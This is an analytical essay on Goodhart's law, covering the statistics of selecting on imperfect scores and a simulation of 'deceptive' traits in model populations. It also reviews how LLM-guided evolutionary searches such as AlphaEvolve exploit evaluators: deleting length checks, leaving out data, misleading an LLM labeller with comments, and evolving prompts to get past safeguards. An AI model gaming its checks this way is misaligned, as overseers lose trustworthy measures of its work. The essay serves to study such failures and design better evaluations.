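Wang and colleagues propose this as part of a hypothesis that combines findings from many other papers. It is a reasonable account of how the loop can fail, but their claim that it "often" does is hard to judge without experiments that compare adapting evaluators with fixed ones under the same training. They also list co-evolving evaluators and models among the possible remedies. Hillis's experiment suggests that this works only if a model's failures can be verified, since his parasites earned a point only when a network left a list unsorted, which a simple check could confirm. In language model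 training, the closest equivalents are programs that check mathematical answers or run unit tests. Wang and colleagues caution that even these usually check only the final result, so a correct guess with invented reasoning still gets full marks.

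## Theory of when selection improves the score and not the quality

Some of the populations in these experiments improved, and others merely scored better. Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the difference. Split a candidate's score into two parts,

*X* = *V* + *E*,

where *V* is the intended quality and *E* is whatever else the test adds or takes away. *E* covers luck as well as test-specific adaptation. Selection acts on *X* alone, so *V* rises only to the extent that high scorers owe their scores to it.

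### One round with ordinary errors

Suppose that *V* and *E* are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A developer tests 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. For the expected highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation

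(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>,

which is about 2.5 for 100 draws. The winner's expected score is therefore about 3.55. Since the two parts vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.77.

On a new test with fresh errors, the winner would score about 1.77, half its earlier score, but a candidate picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. With 10,000 candidates, the winner would score about 5.45 on the original test and have a quality of about 2.72. In this example, selecting from more candidates widens the gap between score and quality but still improves quality.

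Selection improves quality less when the test is noisier. On average, the share of the winning score that comes from quality is the variance of *V* divided by the variance of *X*. If *E* had a variance of 9, that share would be a tenth, and the top scorer of 100 would have a score of about 7.9 and a quality of about 0.79.

Stricter selection makes the score less useful for ranking the candidates that remain. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* proves that with normally distributed errors, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this case benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, because quality still keeps rising.

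### When a few errors are very large

Now suppose the score equals the quality exactly, except that one candidate in a thousand happens to use a loophole worth 10 extra points. If the pool contains any such candidates, one of them almost always wins, however low its quality.

| Candidates tested | Winner's expected quality, no loophole | Winner's expected quality, with the loophole |
|---|---|---|
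| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.37 |

Ten candidates will rarely include one that exploits the loophole, while a thousand will include one 63% of the time. Testing more candidates therefore improves the winner's quality at first and then reduces it. The loophole still raises the expected winning score for a thousand candidates from 3.24 to about 7.7.

This loophole has a fixed size, so a large enough pool would contain many candidates that use it, and the best of those would win. Some kinds of error have no upper limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so a larger sample keeps turning up much larger values. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score almost always comes from one enormous error.

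In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied selection that keeps every candidate scoring above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. They assumed that quality *V* and error *E* are independent. They proved that if *E* has a heavy tail, and a sufficiently heavier one than *V*, the expected quality of the survivors returns to the average of the unselected pool. If the tail of *E* is lighter than any exponential and *V* has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to the first result, although the survivors in that case are on average no worse than candidates picked at random.

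*On Goodhart's law* shows how expected quality approaches that limit when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, expected quality rises towards 1 and then falls back towards 0.5. For small errors, the fall starts roughly where the fraction of candidates kept equals the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the quality. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.99, that fraction is about 14%, and keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A high correlation in the whole pool is therefore poor evidence that strict selection is safe, unless one also knows something about the largest errors.

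Large errors in a score are hard to detect. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, which score a language model's outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by another language model were roughly normally distributed. The distribution of its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens was harder to classify. Because random samples seldom reach the extremes, the team also searched directly for inputs with very high rewards, but the rewards it found were small. This is mildly reassuring about one reward model. But the team could measure only the total reward, not the error in it, and failing to find a large error does not rule one out. They also think that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

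### When quality and error are linked

Many changes that raise *E* lower *V*. For example, a gait tuned to simulated friction may grip a real floor less well. To represent this trade-off, suppose *V* has a variance of 1, *E* has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, which gives a correlation of −0.75.

The variance of the scores is then 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, exactly as in the first example, so the best of 100 again scores about 3.55. Its expected quality is different. For normal distributions, each extra point of score changes the expected quality by

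(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of *V*, *b* the variance of *E* and *c* their covariance. Here this is −0.5/2, or −0.25, and the winner has an expected quality of about −0.89. It is worse than a random pick. In the first example, a winner with the same score had a quality of 1.77. The two pools produce identical distributions of scores, so no analysis of the scores could tell a developer which one they had. Only a separate measurement of quality could.

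Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the same slope and conclude that quality rises, but they assume that quality varies more than the test-specific part of the score. This assumption guarantees their result, because the covariance *c* cannot exceed the square root of *ab* in size, so *a* + *c* must be positive whenever *a* is bigger than *b*. With normal distributions, selecting on the score lowers quality only if the test-specific part varies more than quality and also trades off against it strongly enough.

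The result can be worse under other distributions. *On Goodhart's law* constructs one in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but the most extreme errors occur among the worst candidates. As selection gets stricter, the expected quality of the top scorers falls without limit.

The same paper also simulates an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The score differed from the goal only in assuming a weaker drift than the user really had. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, score and true value had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, although another version had a true value of 56,539. The paper presents this only as suggestive, which seems right for a toy model with one adjustable setting, but it does show that the cause can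 be as ordinary as one wrong assumption about the user.

### Adding inheritance

So far the developer has picked a winner once. In evolution, the winners' offspring form the next pool, so heritable changes in *V* and *E* can add up over many generations, while luck cannot.

Biologists predict such changes with an equation named after the geneticist Russell Lande. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, gives it as

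Δ*z* = *Gβ*.

Δ*z* lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. *G* is a table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. *β*, the selection gradient, lists how strongly relative fitness depends on each trait when the others stay the same.

Treat *V* and *E* as two traits with the variances and covariance of the last example, all of it heritable. The score counts both parts equally, so let both gradients be 1. Then

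change in *V* = (1 × 1) + (−1.5 × 1) = −0.5,

change in *E* = (−1.5 × 1) + (4 × 1) = 2.5.

The average score rises by 2 while the average quality falls by 0.5. A gradient of 1 is very strong. With a gradient of 0.1, the changes per generation would be a tenth as large, and ten generations would produce the same total change if *G* stayed the same.

The first term in each sum is the direct response to selection on that trait, and the second is the indirect response to selection on the other trait. In the example, selection favours quality and has a direct effect of +1 on *V*, but this is outweighed by the indirect effect of −1.5. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* splits the equation in the same way to separate the two responses in flowering plants. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild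 red deer, uses the same mathematics to describe how genetic covariances deflect a population from the path along which its fitness would rise fastest.

Lande's equation holds only under some conditions. The models that *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* reviews assume that many genes affect each trait and that the trait follows a normal distribution. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, stresses that the single-trait version relies strongly on a normal distribution of the parents' genotypes, which nobody can observe. The equation therefore suits a gait that changes a little at a time much better than a program repair in which one edit empties the output. The table with the loophole is more useful for abrupt changes like that.

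Selection can also use up the variation in a trait, and then it cannot move that trait further until mutation supplies more. Suppose that *V* and *E* are independent and both start with a variance of 1, with gradients of 1 as before. Good solutions are hard to improve, so let the heritable variance of *V* halve in each generation, while mutation keeps producing new ways to fit the test and holds the variance of *E* at 1. *V* then gains 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total that never exceeds 2, while *E* gains 1 every generation. After ten generations the score has risen by about 12, of which 10 is test-specific. The share of each generation's gain that is real falls from half in the first generation to almost none in the tenth.

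The program-repair and robot experiments could not show whether the gap between score and quality keeps growing as selection reuses a test. In this model, it grows as long as new heritable ways to fit that test keep appearing, even without a trade-off between fitting the test and quality. Changing the test every generation, as random down-sampling does, counteracts this growth by making much of the heritable part of *E* a matter of luck.

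### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways a score can diverge from a goal into four kinds, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that several often occur together.

Picking the best of 100 candidates when the scores have normal errors is an example of the regressional variant. Anyone who selects on an imperfect score also selects for its errors. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable, but it is the easiest variant to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and suggests a statistical correction. In the best-of-100 example, that would mean halving the winner's score to estimate its quality.

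In the extremal variant, selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. A simplified model can be accurate enough for ordinary candidates but fail for extreme ones, as the simulated friction did for the four-legged robot's gaits. What the score measures can also change suddenly, as when the forces in Feldt's braking simulator grew too large to store. Halving the scores would not have corrected that error. *Embedded Agency* calls this variant harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

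These two variants need only selection, and Manheim and Garrabrant name evolution as one form of selection. The causal variant requires somebody to intervene. In their example, scores on two school tests are correlated because both reflect a student's abilities, including test-taking skill. If a teacher drills the class in test-taking, both scores can rise while the correlation between them weakens. Random mutation followed by selection involves no such intervention. But a developer who revises a model after reading its test results, or trains it on material that resembles the test, is intervening in much the same way as the teacher.

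In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal responds to the score, as when people in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Ofria's organisms had no goals, but the test and the live population exerted opposing pressures on them, which produced a similar result.

### Discarding models and training against the test

A developer who has a test for bad behaviour can leave the training alone, test the finished model, and discard it and train another if it fails. Alternatively, the developer can build the test into training and revise the model until it passes. Both methods favour models that score well on the test, but there is an argument that they differ in kind.

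Suppose 10% of the models a developer produces are good, every good model passes, and one in nine bad models also passes. Of 100 models, 10 good ones and 10 bad ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good, up from 10%.

Suppose the developer revises the models that fail the test. If a small change would let a bad model pass without affecting its other behaviour, the developer will probably find that change before finding a way to make the model good.

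| Use of the test | Good models passing | Bad models passing | Share of passing models that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard failures | 10 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 50% |
| Revise, so that half the bad models pass | 10 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 18% |
| Revise, so that all of them pass | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10% |

Discarding failures selects the top scorers from an unchanged joint distribution of *V* and *E*. Revision creates new variation where the score is easiest to raise.

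The reply is that any use of an imperfect test shifts the pool. Developers don't draw models at random until one passes. They change the training method after a failure and keep the methods whose models did well, so even a test that they apply only to finished models guides what they build next. And revision can make some bad models good. What matters is the product of two ratios:

The ratio of good to bad models among those that pass equals the ratio among all models, multiplied by the pass rate of good models divided by the pass rate of bad models.

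Revision usually lowers the second ratio, but it may raise the first. In the example, revision that lets half the bad models pass is still better than discarding failures if it also raises the share of good models above one-third. If it raised that share to 50%, two-thirds of the passing models would be good. Revision also saves money, because discarding failures takes an average of five training runs to get one pass.

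The arithmetic favours neither side in general, because the answer depends on what revision does to bad models, which is a factual question. Measurement provides a stronger reason to keep a test out of training. After training against a test, a developer cannot use the same test to confirm that the share of good models has risen, because a pass now carries less information whether or not it has.

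Discarding failures also works less well if the attempts resemble one another, as they probably would if the same people designed all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every model the developer can produce is good and a 90% chance that every one is bad. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will always get one eventually, but it will be good only 10% of the time, the same as without the test. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being good, but after even one failure the chance is zero, because a good model would have passed.

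When developers apply a filter to successive generations of models, each built on the survivors of the last, the filter acts as a fitness function even if nobody trains against it. Suppose the developer builds the next models as slight variations on the ones that passed. If the descendants of the bad models inherit whatever let those models pass, nearly all of them will pass too. A second round of the same test would then leave the share of good models at about 50%, whereas a second test with the same error rates but independent errors would raise it to 90%.

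### A simulated population of AI models

Eicher's 2026 simulation combines several of these elements. *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, an earlier account of the same work, gives the settings. Each simulated model is a set of 50 "beliefs" from a pool of 3,000, and each belief consists of two numbers, a true value and a test signal. A test has 75 questions in most runs, and each question activates about a tenth of the beliefs at random. A model's score is the average signal of its activated beliefs, weighted by how strongly they respond. There are 300 models in each of 100 generations. Higher scores make a model more likely to be copied, and true value has no effect on which models are copied.

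A belief counts as deceptive if its value is negative and its signal positive, regardless of intent. In the simplest runs, signal and value followed a joint normal distribution, and fewer deceptive beliefs survived when the two were more closely correlated. The later runs drew beliefs from three clusters instead.

| Cluster | Average true value | Average test signal |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
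| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deceptive | −0.7 | 0.7 |

Individual beliefs vary around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for value and 0.3 for signal. Within a cluster, value and signal are unrelated.

In the most striking result, the deceptive share started at 0.1 and ended at 0.318, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.1 is the weight of the deceptive cluster, while the other clusters have weights of 0.3 each. The 0.318 is the share of beliefs in any cluster that have a negative value and a positive signal, and about three in ten neutral beliefs fit that description. If the program rescales the weights to add up to one, the starting share by the second measure is already about 0.30. Just deleting every starting belief with a negative signal would raise it to about 0.34. So the rise is small, and no larger than one would expect from any selection on the signal.

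Most of the rest follows from giving benign and deceptive beliefs equal signals on average. The test cannot distinguish an average benign belief from an average deceptive one, so it can only favour both over neutral beliefs. In the runs that added mutation, by swapping beliefs at random at a rate of 1%, the clusters had weights of 0.3 for benign, 0.3 for neutral and 0.4 for deceptive, which gave the starting beliefs an average value of −0.04. Without the neutral beliefs, the average would be −0.10. Eicher found that with mutation, the average value fell from −0.058 under the weakest selection pressure to −0.083 under the strongest. Both figures lie between −0.04 and −0.10, as expected if selection did little except remove neutral beliefs.

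The simulation is more informative about the effect of mutation. Without mutation, offspring are exact copies, so selection can only choose among the 300 starting models. The average signal in the stock is 0.55, and the formula for the highest of *n* draws puts the best of 300 such models at about 0.70. Under the strongest selection pressure, Eicher's runs ended at an average score of 0.698 without mutation and 0.962 with it. Nearly all the improvement beyond the best starting model therefore depended on new combinations of beliefs, and this increase in score added no value.

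Eicher then tried changing the test during the run. In one version, the evaluator periodically added questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs. In another, the program simulated an improving evaluator by raising the correlation between signal and value in steps. A third version combined both changes with mutation. Eicher ran each version 53 times, and the table gives the differences from runs with a fixed test and no mutation.

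| Version | Test score | True value | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing test | +0.010, possibly chance | −0.060 | Not reported |
| Better evaluator | −0.101 | +0.048, borderline | −0.044 |
| Both, with mutation | −0.006, possibly chance | +0.122 | −0.087 |

Questions aimed at deceptive beliefs lowered the true value, which seems odd. Eicher suggests that the new questions temporarily disrupt the population. A simpler explanation is the scoring rule. When a question activates a deceptive belief, the model gets credit for that belief's signal, which is usually high, so asking about deceptive beliefs more often probably rewarded the models that held them. A new question helps only if the evaluator can recognise a bad answer to it, as was possible with a simple check in Hillis's sorting experiment.

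The better evaluator raised the true value because the program made the signal track that value more closely, so the direction of this result was built into the simulation. The new finding is that the gain was small without mutation, probably because copying had already removed most of the variety by the time the evaluator improved. Mutation supplied new variants for the improved evaluator to select from.

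The combined version also aimed for a higher correlation than the version with only the better evaluator, 0.95 instead of 0.9, and updated slightly more often. Eicher did not run the changes in pairs, so the results can't show whether the changing test helped or hurt the combined version. The reduction in deceptive beliefs was also modest, given that they made up about 42% of the starting stock in these runs.

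Eicher intends mutation to stand for fine-tuning and similar changes, and copying to stand for the way successful models shape their successors. Those parallels are reasonable, but the outcome depends mostly on the signals the test gives for good and bad traits, which the simulation takes as given. For a real model, someone would have to measure those signals by comparing what the test rewards with how the model behaves where the test has had no influence.

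## Evolutionary search with language models writing the mutations

Mutation in Eicher's simulation swapped beliefs at random, and GenProg deleted or copied code without information about its purpose. In a newer kind of evolutionary search, a language model writes the mutations, as it did for the Core War programs. The model receives a program and a description of the problem, and returns a change that might raise the score. The best-known such system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. These searches have produced new mathematical results and faster software, along with many new exploits.

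### Mutations that draw on the problem description

As Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, explain, an AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple program to start from, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. The evaluation function serves as the fitness function. The system then repeats these steps:

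1. Choose a parent from the stored programs, favouring high scorers.
2. Build a prompt from the problem description, the parent's code and some other good programs.
3. Ask a language model for an improved version, usually as an edit to the parent.
4. Run the new program and score it.
5. Store the program with its score and return to step 1.

High-scoring programs thus become the examples that the language model works from in the next round. The selection pressure can be strong. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) uses settings from OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve. Under these settings, 70% of parents come from the top fifth of programs, so each program in that fifth is about nine times as likely to become a parent as each program below it.

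An AlphaEvolve run can last for days and generate tens of thousands of programs, but smaller searches are cheap. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three open-source systems to ten problems in computer engineering. Each 100-round run took at most eight hours and cost no more than $30.

Selection works as before, but a language model now writes the variants. Random edits usually break a program and almost never produce a large, coordinated change. A language model can write a whole new algorithm in one step and borrow ideas from other fields. In Cheng and colleagues' searches, one program allocated computing resources with a method once used to divide seats in the US Congress, and another ordered database transactions with a voting rule.

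Random mutation mostly found simple exploits, but a language model can also write elaborate ones. One AlphaEvolve user told Bäuerle and colleagues about a program that defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

Unlike random mutation, a language model can also use details of the test results. Cheng and colleagues varied how much detail the model received in a search for a way to run jobs on cheap cloud machines that may become unavailable at any time. When the model received only the overall cost, the search cut costs by 7.7%. Adding the five worst scenarios raised the cut to 13.0%, but with a full breakdown of every test case it was only 10.2%, a drop they attribute to overfitting. This is only one problem, but it suggests that detailed test results can help a search fit the test as well as improve the program.

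### Missing checks and noisy scores

When a language model reads a long prompt, it caches intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word). This cache can take up more memory than the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for a rule that discards most of the cache with little loss of accuracy. Each candidate program returned a list of tokens to keep, and the evaluator measured how well the model still did its tasks.

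One mutation removed the few characters of code that cut the list to its permitted length. The program then kept every entry and got a falsely high score, because the evaluator did not check the list's length. The team added a strict check on the number and validity of the entries, and had the evaluator reject violations instead of giving them a low score. A random deletion could have produced this exploit just as easily, so it depended little on the language model's abilities.

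Cheng and colleagues met a similar problem with a load balancer for language models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The balancer had to spread the experts across processors so that each processor had a similar amount of work. One candidate achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The team then required every expert to have at least one copy on a processor.

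Noise caused the trouble in a Google DeepMind study, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The study used AlphaEvolve to design activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Starting from a simple probe, AlphaEvolve generated and scored about 2,500 designs.

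Training a probe starts from random numbers, and some starting points happen to do better on the chosen score than others. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in the search came from this luck. The final design had a weighted error of 2.53% on separate test data, compared with 3.53% for the first design. This gain was smaller than the scores during the search had suggested, as expected when *E* consists partly of luck. To address this, they trained each candidate from several random starting points before scoring it.

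They also used AlphaEvolve to look for prompts that would get past a model's safeguards. Some of the evolved prompts were so long that they crashed the servers, and the score counted a missing reply as a success. Counting missing replies as failures reduced the problem.

For similar projects, Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a short run, checking it on measures that the search does not optimise, and finding out why those measures lag behind before starting a longer run. This is sensible, but once those measures are used to guide a redesign, they are no longer a held-out test, so the final program needs a new held-out test.

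The evaluator can itself be a language model, and candidates can then score well by misleading it. Dharna and colleagues cite a system that generated puzzles and used a model to label them. Comments in the puzzles misled the labelling model, so the generator appeared to perform better than it did. Removing the comments before labelling would prevent this, although other parts of a puzzle might still mislead the model.

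### How often a search ends in an exploit

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. The researchers describe exploits as a frequent failure, and one participant said that runs that seemed to be going well were often cheating. The study does not report how many experiments were affected, but the team works at Google DeepMind and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

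Before an experiment began, a critique agent read its set-up. The agent was a language model with a list of exploits the AlphaEvolve team had already seen, so it automated the kind of questions Weimer recommends asking about software tests. It caught many common loopholes before the search could use them, but new exploits still often appeared during runs. The participants usually handled these by starting a short run, watching it, and restarting it with a revised score. Nobody ran matching experiments without the critique agent, so its effect is unmeasured.

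In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how often the best program in a run did the whole job. They analysed 600 runs of 200 rounds each, across five tasks and three search methods.

| Task | What the scoring accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
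| Sending data between clouds | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between clouds | A plan that misreported its price | 2 of 113 |
| Assigning language models to processors | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The scoring programs for the last two tasks check the output themselves, which probably explains the zeros. The other rates are minimums, because they leave out runs in which an exploit appeared but did not come first, and they include only the kinds of exploit that the checks could recognise.

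Developers usually keep the best result of many runs, so even an exploit rate of 3 in 120 matters. If each run independently has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, 40 runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one. An exploit that scores far above the legitimate programs will then be selected. This happened with the transaction schedules. One method's best program scored about five times as high as the best from independent sampling, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Without the exploits, that method's advantage was 2%.

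Selection also spread the exploit within runs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. Once that happens, a search that builds its prompts from high-scoring programs mostly gives the language model examples of the exploit.

Exploit rates depend on the model as well as the scoring. When Oved and colleagues repeated the transaction task with a different language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found no exploits among the 118 best programs they checked.

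### Inspecting candidates before they can be parents

Ishibashi and colleagues tried to stop this spread with a second agent. Their system, Vesper, uses coding agents that can read files, run programs and fix their own mistakes before submitting a candidate. After the candidate is scored, the second agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper keeps rejected programs out of the pool of parents.

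The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. The best human solution reaches 2.634. The team ran each version twice with the same token budget. In some of the runs without inspection, the highest recorded score was above ten billion. The team afterwards discarded every score above 3 from the runs without inspection.

| Model writing the programs | Could read records of earlier attempts | Share judged to be exploits | Best valid score with inspection | Best valid score without |
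|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

These scores do not support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that inspection helped the stronger model. The best valid score was never higher with inspection, and in three of the four comparisons it was lower. Two runs per version are too few to conclude that inspection did harm, but it does use tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates.

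The task was also a poor test of whether inspection is useful. A score of ten billion obviously did not come from a real packing, so a simple cut-off after the run could exclude it just as well. The experiment does not test how well the second agent catches exploits with believable scores, which a cut-off would miss.

The study also concludes that more capable models exploit the scoring more often. The difference here is large, but it is between only two models on one task. The weaker model was also the inspector throughout, so its zeros come from judging its own programs. The runs without inspection offer some independent support, since the weaker model never produced an impossible score in them.

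Oved and colleagues found no exploits in circle packing, although their basic task was similar to Vesper's. They used a different language model and scoring program, and Vesper's agents worked in a directory that also contained the evaluation code. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed.

### Restricting edits and patching loopholes

Another option is to restrict what the language model can change. Cheng and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only a marked section. In one search, a program was supposed to assign language models to processors without exceeding their memory. A rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the program caught the error and carried on as if there were no limit. In a search for cheap ways to send data between clouds, a rewrite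 left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90%.

In both cases, the rewrite changed code that should have been off limits, which restricting edits would have prevented. We can't tell from these two cases how much restrictions help. They also make it harder to try a different overall design, so Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with restrictions and allowing full rewrites later if the search needs more variety. Restrictions also can't stop a program from returning a bad answer through the editable section, as the cache program did.

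Developers can instead wait for an exploit, close the loophole and let the search continue. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this in simulated rule systems, many based on real regulations such as those for drug patents and airline tickets. A language model proposed strategies for scoring well under the rules. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, and later strategies had to obey all the added rules.

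The main experiments used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely, so they are better evidence about patching than about evolution. In five of the rule systems, the team continued for 100 rounds. The highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism intact, so later strategies used the same mechanism while technically complying with the new rules.

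Liu and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search over strategies, without changing the model. The loopholes it found took about as many separate patches to close as those found by reinforcement learning, but they disappeared sooner when the same growing set of patches applied to all the strategies.

Language models ran the simulation and decided what counted as a match with a known loophole, and written regulations leave more room for interpretation than code does. In code, checking that a list has exactly the permitted number of entries completely closes the loophole of using a list of the wrong length. But the result agrees with Krcah's experience with jumping creatures, where patching one trick left a similar one available. Patching did lower the scores that exploits could reach, which is useful even if there are always more exploits to find.

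### Why background knowledge is not enough

*AI Finds A Way* addresses the hope that a language model trained on a great deal of code will write load balancers that use all the experts. Dharna and colleagues compiled it from 26 first-hand accounts, which represent the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen were new accounts from the scientists involved. The rest came from publications and public interviews, and the team contacted some of those researchers for clarification or new details.

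The collection mostly leaves out staged tests, such as those that put a model in a fictional company to see whether it will blackmail someone. It was meant to gather surprises that arose while researchers were trying to do something else. This makes it more relevant to ordinary development, where developers aren't trying to provoke exploits.

The cases from AlphaEvolve and similar systems support the collection's conclusion that training on internet-scale data has not removed the old failures. Testing its further claim, that such training can "supercharge" them, requires comparing models on the same task. The best such comparison here is a small experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues.

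A language model's sensible habits offer limited protection, because a large enough search finds even rare exploits. Suppose one proposal in a thousand contains an exploit that outscores every legitimate program. A search with 2,500 independent proposals, the size of the one for activation probes, then has a 92% chance of producing at least one such exploit. If the model proposes them a tenth as often, the chance is still 22%.

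### What these searches discover when the checks are sound

Searches with thorough checks have made real discoveries. AlphaEvolve improved methods for multiplying matrices that had stood for more than 50 years, and it beat the best human packing of 26 circles. Several of the mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues followed have published papers on their findings. In problems like circle packing, a short calculation can confirm that the circles stay inside the square and do not overlap, so a high score that passes the check is the result the designer wanted.

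Engineering problems rarely allow such a complete check, but a few firm requirements can help a lot. Search on the load-balancing task that had earlier led to idle experts also found a program that balanced the load as well as an unpublished program from a leading AI company and ran 13 times as fast. For sending data between clouds, however, none of Cheng and colleagues' searches beat the published solution.

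The search for a cache rule also succeeded. At its strongest compression, which discards 88% of the cache, the new rule scored 84.6 on a standard test with one model, compared with 69.2 for the best existing rule of its type. But evolution contributed little to the last stage. Poudel and colleagues' final starting program already scored about 91.2 at a slightly milder compression, and evolution raised that to 91.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from the researchers, who looked at test results and redesigned the problem several times when progress stalled, changing what the search could use.

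To measure how much evolution adds to the language model's own ability, Oved and colleagues compared it with asking the model for thousands of independent programs and keeping the best. An evolutionary step uses about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt, because its prompt includes earlier programs. With equal token budgets and the exploits removed, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved placing points to avoid small triangles, a task in which repeated small improvements kept helping.

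Those margins probably understate evolution's advantage, because its scores were still rising when the comparison ended, while the scores from independent sampling had nearly levelled off. The margins also vary with the model. On the task of sending data between clouds, evolution led by at most 5% with the first model but by more than 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

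## How developers choose among models, and what reuse does to capability benchmarks

AlphaEvolve selects among programs that a language model has written, whereas AI developers select among language models, often by their scores on capability benchmarks. These benchmarks are shared collections of test tasks that the whole field may use for years. In theory, this reuse should gradually make a benchmark a less accurate measure of capability. Researchers who looked for this effect found less of it than they expected, at least in the older benchmarks.

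### Where scores decide what survives

Selection begins during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In an idealised version, a shortcut that raises the score becomes more common among the attempts, as a useful mutation does in a population. In real training, all the attempts come from the same weights, so a change that favours one also affects the others.

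Developers also save copies of a model at different stages of training, called checkpoints, and choose among them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists examples from published papers and code. The official example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, tests the model after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. For some small tasks, the developers of Google's language model BERT trained it from several random starting points and kept the version with the best score.

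After a test, developers may change the training data or the settings, stages and rewards used in training. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities, and says that evaluation results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions. The same scores can therefore influence both what staff work on next and which model they release.

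Developers often choose which model to release from several finished candidates. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a developer typically ends up with several variants that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks. A clear lead on a public leaderboard can then settle the choice.

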